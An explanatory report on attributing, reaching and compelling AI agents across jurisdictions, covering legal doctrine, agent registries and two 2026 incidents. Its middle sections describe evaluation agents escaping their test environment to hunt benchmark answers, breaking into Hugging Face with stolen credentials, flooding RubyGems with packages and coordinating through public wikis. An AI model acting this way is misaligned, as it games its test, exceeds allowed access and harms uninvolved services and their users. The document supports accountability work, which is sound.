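# Locating distributed AI agents for legal enforcement across jurisdictions

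## What it takes to find, reach and compel an AI agent in several countries

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software, credentials and tools that let it carry out tasks with little human direction, such as writing and running code, answering email or making payments. Its operator is the person or company that starts it and can stop it. Its developer is the person or company that trained the model, and sometimes one company is both. The developer, the operator and the victims of an agent's fraud can each be in a different country, and the agent can run on servers in several more.

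Law enforcement is much less mobile than an AI agent, because police officers, bailiffs and regulators can seize property or make arrests in their own state but almost nowhere else without another state's consent. When an agent does harm across borders, the authorities therefore need an enforcement hook, meaning a person, business or asset within a state's power through which the state can stop or change what the agent does. Whether they find one depends on where the different parts of the agent are located.

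### The parts of an agent

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts the actors behind AI systems into seven roles, from chip makers and cloud companies to model developers and end users. It sorts them by role because one company can fill several. Google, for instance, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, and develops and deploys models.

An AI agent consists of several separable parts. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Operators run the model on processors, which they often rent from a compute provider. Controlling software feeds the model its instructions and carries out the steps the model generates, using credentials (passwords and digital keys) to get into accounts. Most agents also store a memory of earlier work and logs of what they did.

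| Part | Copying and moving | Who can switch it off or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with access can copy the file and send it abroad | The developer, if it keeps the weights and sells only access to the model; nobody, once others have downloaded them |
| Compute | Nobody can copy a processor, but an operator can move the work to other machines | The compute provider, or the authorities where the machines stand |
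| Controlling software | As easy to copy as any program | The operator |
| Credentials | Easy to copy, but useless once the issuer stops accepting them | The bank, email service or other business that issued them |
| Memory and logs | The operator can copy, move or delete its own; other businesses often hold logs too | Whoever stores them, though deleting them seldom stops the agent |
| Operator | A person can travel, and a company can re-register elsewhere | The state where the operator lives or keeps assets |
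| Developer | Slow to move, with staff, offices and contracts | Any state where it does business |
| Money | Crosses borders in seconds | A bank, or the issuer of some digital tokens, by freezing it |
| Victims | Mostly stay where they are | They, their banks and their phone companies can cut off contact |

An agent's weights, software and memory are information, so seizing them in one country leaves copies in other countries untouched. By contrast, Curl and Rozenshtein call computing power excludable, because a chip can perform only so many operations at a time, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using its full capacity. Cloud companies already measure each customer's use for billing, and they can revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account.

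The weakness is that customers can switch providers. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that developers facing heavy requirements may move to providers in less regulated countries. An operator who has kept the weights and the controlling software only needs to rent other computers to start the agent again, and there are more places to rent them if the agent needs less computing power.

Logs are also often the best evidence of who set an agent running. Four British regulators work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system of several agents may have features that trace actions and data from one agent to the next. The data protection regulator among the four requires traceable logs. Fraudsters are unlikely to keep such logs, so investigators depend on the records of the businesses the fraudsters used.

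### Attribute, reach, compel

The first step is attribution, which means tying an agent's act to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. An investigator usually starts with a trace on the victim's side, such as a network address, a phone number or the account that received the money. Each trace leads to a business whose customer records lead to another address or account, and so to another business. The trail may cross a border at every step, and it ends wherever a business kept no records or accepted a false name. Attribution has been slow and has sometimes failed.

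Even a complete trail may not settle who is legally liable. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes what the DRCF calls the "many hands problem": one company provides the model, another builds a system around it, a third puts the system to use, and all contribute to the harm. It reports a division of labor in which the model's provider handles monitoring and emergency controls, the system's provider adapts those tools to the setting, and the company that deploys the system oversees it during operation. This division is sensible for businesses that cooperate with regulators, but it does not settle who pays when all three contributed to the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers. When harm arises from the interaction of many agents that each look benign alone, as the DRCF warns it can,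 even the facts may not show who is responsible.

Reaching someone means bringing them under a state's power. This is simple if they live in that state. If they don't, the state can look for assets, staff or customers that they would not want to lose, or ask another state for help.

Compelling an AI agent requires someone the court can penalize heavily enough to matter and someone able to carry out its order. These are often different people. The developer of an open-weight model may be based near the regulator but unable to switch off copies that others have downloaded. The agent's operator could shut it down with one command, but may live beyond the reach of any court that wants to act.

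Authorities can sometimes act against an AI agent before they have identified its operator. A court can order a compute provider to close the account the agent runs on, because the court only has to identify the account. This stops the agent for the time being, but the operator can still open another account under another name.

### Jurisdiction to prescribe, adjudicate and enforce

Lawyers divide a state's authority over cross-border conduct into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules for conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to have courts decide a case, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance. A state can easily have the first two without the third.

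The classic authority is the Lotus case. On August 2, 1926, the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the Bozkourt, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its crew for a collision on the high seas. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey by its president's casting vote after the judges split six to six.

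The majority reasoned that a state may, within its own territory, apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless a rule of international law forbids it. But a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Turkey complied with this limit because it made the arrest in a Turkish port. If the Lotus had sailed straight home, Turkey would have had the same criminal code and court but no defendant. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, and many lawyers doubt that states are as free to apply their laws to events abroad as the majority thought. The rule against exercising power on foreign territory remains much more widely accepted.

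The judges also gave weight to where the officer's mistake took effect, which was aboard a Turkish ship that they treated like Turkish territory. American courts developed a similar idea, the effects doctrine, in competition law. In the Alcoa case of 1945, a federal appeals court held that US law covers an agreement that foreigners make abroad if they intend it to affect American imports and it does. Britain and other governments protested for decades. The European Union's courts now accept a version limited to effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

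The effects doctrine makes prescribing law for AI agents easier than enforcing it. A state whose residents lose their savings to an agent's fraud can usually apply its fraud law to the operator, wherever the operator is. Every other state with victims can do the same, and their demands may conflict.

Adjudicating is somewhat harder, because courts want a link between the defendant and the place, such as a home, a business or harm done there. A court may still rule against a defendant who stays away, but it can collect only within its own territory unless courts elsewhere agree to enforce the judgment.

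### Google v. Equustek

These problems all arose in one Canadian dispute, which involved websites rather than agents. Equustek makes devices that let industrial equipment from different manufacturers communicate. In April 2011 it sued its former distributor, Datalink, alleging that Datalink had used its trade secrets to build a rival device. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling from an unknown location through a growing network of websites. There was little doubt about who was responsible. The list of defendants in the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018) begins with Datalink's principal, Morgan Jack, and three aliases. A Canadian court issued an arrest warrant for the main individual defendant, who was still at large in 2017.

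Equustek turned to Google, whose search results led customers to Datalink. Google removed more than 300 Datalink websites from its Canadian search results, but not elsewhere. In June 2014 the British Columbia court ordered Google to remove them worldwide. The judge called Google "an innocent bystander" but found no other practical way to stop the sales.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two in June 2017. According to the commentary *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*, the majority held that a court may bind a company outside the lawsuit where its order would otherwise be ineffective. It also held that a court with personal jurisdiction over a company can order its conduct anywhere in the world. Google no longer disputed personal jurisdiction, which rested on its search and advertising business in the province. Most of Datalink's buyers were abroad,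 so an order for Canada alone would have missed most of the sales. It helped that compliance was easy. As IR Global's *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet* points out, Google had only to act on a court-approved list of websites, not police the internet.

The two dissenting judges agreed that Canadian courts have this power but would not have used it here. They thought the order was effectively permanent, even though Equustek had not yet proved its case against Datalink. They also doubted that the order would do much good, and they saw enough evidence that Equustek could sue Datalink in France. The commentary questions the last point, since Datalink could have left France as it had left British Columbia. That objection seems right, and it applies with more force to an operator who can move an AI agent to another country without travelling.

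Google then sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and Equustek filed no opposition. In *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), the court provisionally barred enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in November and issued a final ruling in December. The judge relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. He did not decide whether the order violated the constitutional right to free speech or showed too little respect for other countries' laws.

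Google relied on that ruling to ask the British Columbia court to lift the order. Justice Smith refused in April 2018. American law did not forbid Google to remove the websites, so Google broke no law anywhere by complying. He wrote that it would have been different if a US court had ordered Google to link to them. The California ruling kept anyone from enforcing the Canadian order through US courts, but it did not limit what a Canadian court could demand of a company over which it had personal jurisdiction.

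Canada could apply its law to Datalink and give judgment against it, but could not enforce that judgment. At trial the court awarded damages against the absent defendants that included $1 million for lost sales, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack*, but such an award has little effect on people nobody can find. Canada had all three kinds of jurisdiction over Google, though it could enforce its orders only within Canada. That was enough to change search results worldwide, because Google had a business in Canada to protect.

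Google complied with the order, but Datalink put up new websites, and by late 2017 it had taken nine supplementary orders to cover them. Google argued that this showed the order had failed. Justice Smith concluded the opposite, reasoning that Datalink would not have gone to such trouble to evade an order that did not hurt it. Both can be true, because the order made the business harder to run but left the people running it free to continue. They could set up new websites easily, and copying an AI agent may be even easier.

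### Who can stop it, and where are they?

Courts have to address orders about AI agents to a person or a company, unless legislators adopt proposals to give agents legal personality. They treat websites the same way, and no judge in the Equustek litigation addressed an order to one. The reasons are practical. An agent has no property of its own to seize and no liberty to take away, and shutting down one running copy gives a court no control over the next.

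The four British regulators in the DRCF likewise write in their paper that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". Digital Watch reads the paper as ruling out "my agent did it" as a defense before any UK regulator. The paper is not a statement of regulatory policy, but on October 30, 2026 the same regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. Neither document helps much with an operator outside Britain who ignores British regulators.

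"Where is the agent?" is a poor question for an investigator because it can have several reasonable answers, none of which is enough for a court to decide what to do next. The weights may be on disks in three countries. The agent may run on processors in one country today and another tomorrow, while its memory is held by a storage company in a third and its email account belongs to a business in a fourth.

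It is often possible to identify who can stop an AI agent and where they are. An operator usually holds the controlling software and pays the bills, and that operator usually depends on a few businesses that could refuse to serve it. These people and businesses have addresses, or at least bank accounts. However, the operator may be out of reach, or may have set up the agent so that even they cannot stop it. The relevant people or businesses may also differ depending on whether the aim is to end the current run or prevent the next one.

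### An invented case

Suppose a company in country A trains a language model and publishes the weights. An operator in country D downloads them, adds controlling software and email and telephone accounts, and rents servers from one compute provider in B and another in C. The operator pays both in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them at a fixed price, usually one US dollar. The agent calls people in E, poses as their bank and persuades them to transfer their savings. If either provider closes the operator's account, the software restarts on the other's servers.

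The victims, their banks and their phone companies are in E. E's fraud law covers the operator under the effects doctrine, and its courts can probably hear the case. Its police have some phone numbers, a few network addresses that lead to B and C, and the address of a stablecoin wallet. They do not know that D is involved.

The developer in A is easy to find but cannot recall the weights. Each of the two compute providers can shut down the copy on its own machines, but neither has an office in E or checked who its customer was. The stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze the tokens if someone with power over it asks in time. Only the operator can shut everything down and keep it from restarting, and the operator lives in a state that has no extradition treaty with E.

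## Who was behind the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems

Two real incidents in 2026 began much like that invented case, in which the police have several traces but no name. In May, AI agents flooded RubyGems, the public registry where programmers share Ruby software packages. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both times, OpenAI was the developer of the models and the operator of the agents, and it is a well-known company that any investigator could find. It still took ten days for its involvement to become public after the July break-in, and four months after the May incident.

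### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym that asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test without some of the safeguards that its commercial models have. The agents left their test environment and looked for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they had inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers. By July 9 they were using other people's accounts on outside services. Between July 11 and 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied credentials, source code and some private data. Most of the attack's 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

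Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the break-in public on July 16. The company used its own AI agents to read its detailed logs, which took hours instead of the days people would have needed. It found that the intruder was an autonomous system that apparently used software made for security research and worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments that exist for one job). Hugging Face could not identify the model. It considered a commercial model that someone had tricked out of its safeguards, or an open-weight model with none, but both possibilities turned out to be wrong. The agents carried no identifier that the company could have looked up, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement without a suspect.

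After the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the intruder had accessed any OpenAI data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. The staff who investigated saw no link to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders found the link on July 20. The agents had been keeping files in someone's account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files. They alerted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own intruder had stolen them. It said its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server.

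OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, ten days after the agents first read data from inside Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the announcement came five days after the disclosure.

Identifying who was behind an attack does not settle who is liable, because hacking offenses usually require intent to gain access. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

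### RubyGems, May to September 2026

The earliest package anyone has tied to the agents reached RubyGems on May 5. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12. RubyGems closed registration to new users on May 12 and reopened it on May 16. By May 13, it had removed more than 500 malicious packages. Agents published five more packages on May 26 and 27 and another 83 on June 18.

A member of the registry's security team called the campaign a "major malicious attack", but its purpose baffled the people who studied it. Many of the packages retrieved public documents from the websites of British local councils. The Hacker News said in May that it had no clear idea what the attackers wanted, as it recalls in *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). An analysis published by the security company Socket on May 13 did not mention OpenAI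 or AI agents, according to Johnson (2026) in *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems*.

On September 11, three outside researchers named OpenAI as the attacker. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) gave a dated timeline and their reasons in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. The same day, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Johnson that the company's agents had used RubyGems. This was 129 days after the first package and 123 days after the flood began.

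OpenAI confirmed only part of what Kitts and colleagues allege. They write that the agents tried to steal the digital keys of RubyGems users and ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that publishes documentation for Ruby packages. OpenAI said its agents had used the platform "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The spokesperson told Johnson that the company had not been able to verify the claims about malicious packages and exploitation.

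RubyGems cannot supply the missing evidence. Its technical lead, Colby Swandale, said that access logs showed no misuse of stolen keys, but that the review was limited and inconclusive. A prosecutor or claimant would have to prove particular acts, and OpenAI has admitted only that its agents were on the platform and why they were there.

### What each kind of evidence could identify

An investigator may know which address an attack came from but not which model was involved, or know the model but not who was running it. The two incidents left evidence about all three.

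| Evidence | Hugging Face | RubyGems | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's logs | More than 17,000 events, the list of stolen credentials, an OpenAI hostname | The packages themselves, upload times, throwaway email addresses | Addresses and accounts; sometimes that the intruder was an AI agent |
| Traces at intermediaries | Accounts at four outside services, including one for storage and one for relaying traffic | RubyDoc.info's servers, which fetched the council documents | The account or machine, whose owner may be another victim |
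| Style of the work | Great speed, many sandboxes at once, trial runs of risky commands | AI-written code, "oai" labels, familiar files and tools | An AI agent; sometimes a developer, or a link to another incident |
| Operator's internal records | Logs of each test run and each model | OpenAI's review of its agents' activity | The operator, the model and the task |

Addresses were the easiest thing to find, but many of them led to the wrong people. The agents did some of their work on machines that belonged to a customer of Modal, a compute provider. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had left an access point open to the internet (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Modal's customer records would therefore have led an investigator to someone who had been careless but was not involved in the attacks. The storage account would have led to another uninvolved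 user, whose password had leaked.

The RubyGems attackers were also hard to identify. A British council that checked its server logs would probably have found requests from RubyDoc.info, since that site's machines did the fetching. The registry's account records were little more useful, because the agents signed up with disposable email addresses and used a flaw, since fixed, that let them skip email confirmation.

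The OpenAI hostname was a much better lead than any of these. It belonged to the operator, and Hugging Face or the police might have traced it to OpenAI on their own, though it could also have looked like another machine the intruder had taken over. Together with the stolen credentials and the storage account, it left little doubt. These specific details mattered because the two companies' first public accounts of the break-in did not match. OpenAI wrote of stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The Record called the attack paths "materially different". A reader could have concluded that the accounts described separate attacks, but both companies held the same credentials.

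An agent's behavior is better evidence of what it is than of who runs it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was in a mode that only simulates the result, which would be odd for a saboteur. The agents also downloaded a private archive from a cybersecurity benchmark, though few thieves would have any use for a benchmark's answers. In hindsight, both details suggest an AI system under evaluation, but many companies and universities run such evaluations.

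Even identifying the model might not have helped. Two models took part. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale to the public, so if Hugging Face had recognized it, every OpenAI customer would have been a suspect. The other was a research prototype that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. Recognizing it would have identified the company, but nobody outside OpenAI could have done so, because nobody outside had seen its work before.

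OpenAI was able to answer all of these questions from its internal records. The records show that an agent running on the prototype carried out the main chain of the break-in, and that separate GPT-5.6 agents copied some protected data. They also revealed earlier episodes, such as agents using other people's Hugging Face accounts on May 26, which OpenAI considers unconnected with the July attack. But an operator controls its own records and can decide what to publish from them. Outsiders can check its account only where someone else has records of the same activity, as Hugging Face did.

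### How strong the RubyGems case was before OpenAI confirmed it

Kitts and colleagues worked from publicly available packages and conversations with RubyGems and RubyDoc.info. They had none of OpenAI's records. They write that they do not know why the agents chose this strategy or whether it succeeded.

They first established that an AI had written the packages. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, rated the ones they tested as 100% AI-generated. They note that this is evidence of an agent swarm but doesn't show whose it was.

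Hundreds of the agents' packages also had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openai". These labels are weak evidence by themselves because anyone publishing a package can choose them. Even an honest label would be ambiguous, because an agent that a customer runs on an OpenAI model might well describe itself as OpenAI's. The label would then identify the model's developer but not the agent's operator.

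The best evidence came from a different incident, which Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026) had described a week earlier in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They reported about 18,000 posts by agents that were using the public internet, mostly a dormant German wiki, to share answers during a web-search task. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first test edits to May 11, the day the RubyGems flood began, and counts roughly 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. The researchers could not tell who ran the agents from the network addresses behind the posts. Some addresses belonged to Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, and others to the cloud companies AWS and DigitalOcean, whose billing records outsiders cannot see. But the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed that they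 were.

This gave the researchers a known sample for comparison. The agents that used RubyGems in June targeted 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May agents targeted different files of a similar kind, and 1,397 packages mention r.jina.ai, a public service for retrieving web pages that the wiki agents had used heavily. The software developer Simon Willison, who reviewed the evidence the next day, found this overlap more convincing than the labels or the AI-written code. He explains in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) that it persuaded him because OpenAI had already accepted responsibility for the wiki agents.

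The 83 June packages have the strongest link to the wiki, through the 49 shared files. The roughly 2,000 May packages are linked to it by the labels, a general similarity between the files, and a web service that many unrelated programs also use.

The alternatives are still hard to believe. The packages date from May and June, but the researchers did not publish their findings about the wiki until September 4, so a prankster trying to frame OpenAI would have had to imitate agents that almost nobody had noticed. It is not much more plausible that an ordinary OpenAI customer happened to want the same 49 obscure files.

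On September 10, OpenAI's responsibility was very likely but unproven. The evidence would probably have justified a regulator in demanding the company's records, and it might have satisfied a civil court, where a claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not. A criminal court would have required stronger evidence. The case also depended on OpenAI's earlier admission that the wiki agents were its own. Without that admission, the shared files would have linked two anonymous swarms to each other, and only the agents' statements about themselves would have pointed to the company.

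### Does attribution depend on the operator coming forward?

The July incident suggests that it does. Hugging Face had thorough logs, outside forensic specialists and a report on file with the police, but it learned who was responsible from the operator, OpenAI. OpenAI needed help too. It had logs of its agents' activity from the start, but no one there understood what they meant until Hugging Face had published a disclosure and the two companies had talked. If Hugging Face had kept the break-in secret, OpenAI might have needed much longer.

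RubyGems is partial counter-evidence, because three researchers without any legal powers named the right operator from public material before OpenAI publicly confirmed it. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, reports that people in the RubyGems community told the researchers OpenAI had never informed the registry that its agents were responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations and dislikes both. Either OpenAI still could not find the RubyGems activity in its logs after two similar incidents, or it had found the activity and chose not to tell the registry. If OpenAI could not find it, then an operator needs both good faith and records that let it recognize its own agents' work when a stranger complains.

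The researchers were quite lucky, though. The agents made no serious effort to hide who they belonged to, and gave some files names like "hack.rb" and "evil.rb". Similar agents had left thousands of posts on a public website, and the company behind them answered reporters' questions.

An operator who wished to hide would be a harder case than either. They could easily strip out the labels, and they could run an open-weight model on rented servers so that no developer would have a log of what the agent did. This is one of the possibilities that Hugging Face considered in July, and if it had been correct, there would have been no second company to compare credentials with. Investigators would have only the style of the work, which might connect several attacks, and addresses that lead to compute providers, where the customer may have used a false name.

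The ten days and the 129 days are therefore poor guides to how long it would take to name such an operator, because both periods ended with a company willing to confirm its part. The identifications also came too late to help stop the agents, which had finished with Hugging Face by July 13 and published their last known package on RubyGems on June 18. Hugging Face closed the holes and replaced its credentials, and RubyGems shut its registration page, before either knew who was behind the attacks.

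## Registering agents so that their owners can be found

A register of agents is meant to spare investigators the kind of detective work that followed the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems. People who wanted to run an agent would prove their identity, the register would link the agent to them, and an investigator who had the agent's identifier could later ask for the owner's name. China is building a national register of this kind, although using it is still voluntary.

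### What China requires so far

China's new national standard for identifying AI agents is voluntary, although headlines about "digital ID cards" make it sound compulsory. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported on June 26 that the standard aimed at a unified identity framework for all AI agents. Its seven documents are numbered GB/Z 185-2026, and the letters GB/Z mark them as guidance that companies are free to ignore. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider checks an agent, opens an account for it, gives it a unique code and issues credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Two agents should check each other's credentials before they interact.

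In July, the organizers of a conference on the standard issued the first identity codes to more than 2,000 agents in important industries, according to the state television report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (王 and 夏, 2026). SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, reports that the standards administration plans to make the codes mandatory after testing them in pilots, but gives no date.

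Government policy on registration is also tentative. The Cyberspace Administration of China and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents on May 8, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines only direct officials to "explore" registration platforms. They envisage filing, testing and recalls for sensitive sectors, but regulators still have to decide which uses to allow. Filing a product with a regulator would not identify who is running a particular copy of it. A statute is further off. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster progress on AI legislation.

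China has binding rules on AI. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists labels on AI-generated content and, since July 15, 2026, rules for human-like companion services, but neither set of rules requires operators to register their agents.

There is already more than one register. In October, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened its own agent identity network on a trial basis, according to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, a short notice in the Securities Times (证券时报).

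### Two agencies, each with half of the link

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed Chinese design, a national system due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It is an insiders' account, written before the launch and without usage figures. The lead author, Yifan He, heads a company with a stake in the venture that runs the system.

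The design uses a reference number as the only connection between a person's identity and the list of that person's agents. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, holds the identity records, and the State Information Center, part of China's economic planning agency, holds the list of agents.

To link an agent, a person opens the Center's app, which sends them to the ministry's identity service for a face check. The service tells the Center that the person is real and passes on the reference number, but no name. The number stays the same whenever this person deals with the Center, and every other organization gets a different number for the same person. The face check happens once per person, however many agents they link. (Companies go through the national database of registered organizations instead.)

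The person then installs a connector, a small program from the Center, on their own machine. Each agent has two cryptographic keys, a private one that signs its actions and a public one that lets others check the signature. The Center records the public key and issues a credential, which states that the agent belongs to a verified person but omits the name and reference number. When the agent calls a service that requires proof, the connector generates a new proof from the credential. The service checks and records the proof.

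| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and the person's identity | Any knowledge of the agents |
| State Information Center | Reference number and the person's agents | The person's identity |
| China's internet registry | The agent's public address, which looks like an email address | Any link to a person |
| Services the agent calls | Records of which agent called and when | Reference number and identity |

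If an agent defrauds a bank's customer, the bank's records give the agent's identifier. A court or police authority must first order the Center to hand over that agent's reference number, and then order the ministry to reveal whose number it is. Only that authority receives both pieces of information. He and colleagues stress that rules and separate offices, not mathematics, keep the two apart, and that no software would block an improper order.

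The registered name may also belong to the wrong person. A fraudster can pay someone to pass the face check, and that person can then link any number of agents to their own name. He et al. expect a black market in verified accounts, because every earlier real-name system has produced one.

### Which human, and which agent?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two things an investigator might want to know: which human is behind an AI's act (thin identity) and which AI agent did it (thick identity). Thick identity treats the agent as something with its own lasting goals.

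In their example, set in 2030, a Claude app offers to speed up a home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on a GPT model, and works with a group of cheap Qwen agents that probe the router and nearby access points. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using the neighbors' connections, including a defense contractor's, by entering default passwords. The plan passed through a crowd-sourced mapping service, and an AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that agent, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

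The FBI could find the homeowner because the network was in the house, but the homeowner may know less about what happened than anyone else involved. Thin identity would identify whoever was behind build 3847.20b. Thick identity would show whether the Claude copies were one agent or eighteen, and which of them made the decision. Arbel and colleagues want both because they expect people to supervise agents less and less. The law would then have to deter agents directly, for example by taking their money, and this would work only if the penalty fell on the right agent.

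The A-corp is a proposed kind of company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court. It acts only through a secure digital certificate, which the owners give to an AI manager, and the manager can grant limited permissions to other AIs. Any act under the certificate can be traced to the owners, which supplies thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. A manager that shares control with AIs whose goals differ from its own risks losing the company's money and computing power, so the A-corps that survive should be those that pursue consistent goals.

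The thin half of this proposal works well for contracts and loans, because the other side will not accept them without the certificate. But an agent needs no certificate to log in to a neighbor's router with a default password. The thick half is a prediction about how AIs will behave in a market that does not exist yet.

Chan and colleagues had proposed a lighter scheme in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an ID that lets anyone dealing with the instance look up facts such as its safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. A victim could use the ID at once, without having to persuade the authorities to start a trace, as a victim in China would. These IDs are also more precise than an A-corp's certificate, which may cover hundreds of agents.

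Thin identity matters more to a court trying to reach somebody in another country, since courts give orders to people and companies. Thick identity becomes important when the owner could not have prevented the harm, or when an agent has no owner.

### The argument for registration

The case for a register depends on five premises:

1. A victim can get a legal remedy only from a definite person or company.
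2. A register can link each agent to such a person before the agent does anything.
3. A harmful act leaves a record that contains the agent's identifier.
4. Operators will register, because services refuse agents that are not registered.
5. The state that keeps the register will name the owner when another state asks.

If all five hold, the authorities can find the owner of a harmful agent in any country.

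The need for a definite person is hard to dispute. He and colleagues point out that one can watch an anonymous agent perfectly and still have nobody to sue. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. The state could sue because by then everyone knew whose agents they were. Stand-ins weaken the link between agent and owner, but the link is still useful because investigators can question a stand-in. The Chinese design produces records only at services that ask for proof, so investigators need ordinary evidence for anything an agent does elsewhere. The two premises about refusing service and about cooperation between states are the weakest.

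### Can services turn unregistered agents away?

Some services, such as banks and tax offices, already check who their users are and could demand proof of registration with every request. They could also shut out an agent quickly, because a revoked credential fails at the next check. Blycha and colleagues want organizations in general to admit only registered agents. The more services require registration, the more operators will find it worthwhile.

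However, an agent does not have to identify itself as one. It can open a web page, fill in a form and log in with somebody's password, which may look like a person's activity to the service. To keep out every unregistered agent, a website's operators would therefore have to check human visitors too, and most would rather not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's accounts, and a rule about registered agents would not have prevented that.

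He and colleagues write that their connector ensures no agent can bypass the identity layer. This can only be true of agents that have the connector. Elsewhere they acknowledge that services may accept calls without proof and that their system does not prohibit anyone from running an unlinked agent.

Many victims are not online services. The people the agent telephones in the invented bank fraud, for example, have no credential to check. Refusing service probably works at banks, payment companies and government offices, and perhaps at compute providers if they check their customers, but poorly on the open web. It would still help against fraud, because a thief has to move the money through somebody.

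### Will one state open its register to another?

He and colleagues accept that agent identities are not recognized across borders. A credential from the Chinese system is not valid in Europe, just as a Chinese identity card does not work as a passport, and countries have no agreement to recognize each other's agent credentials.

Accepting the credential would not help a foreign service find the agent's owner. A German website could check a Chinese agent's signature with ordinary software. But if the agent then cheated a customer, a German court would need information from both Chinese agencies to identify the owner. The court cannot compel either agency, so it would have to ask China for help. China would likewise have to ask Germany about an agent registered in Germany.

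He and colleagues argue that a state with a strong rule of law must not answer tracing requests from a state without one, unless the request goes through due process that meets the stronger state's standard. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of states. That seems right for political cases, since a register that answered every request would let foreign governments unmask their critics. Cooperation on ordinary fraud may be easier, because governments that distrust each other still have some interest in catching thieves.

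Maritime law offers a more hopeful precedent. It has long allowed claims against the ship itself when its owners are distant or unknown, as Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*. But a ship must eventually enter a port, as the Lotus did at Constantinople, and an agent doesn't have to. Many shipowners also register their ships in countries with few requirements, and Chaffer and colleagues warn that agents' activity could likewise move to wherever the liability rules are most favorable.

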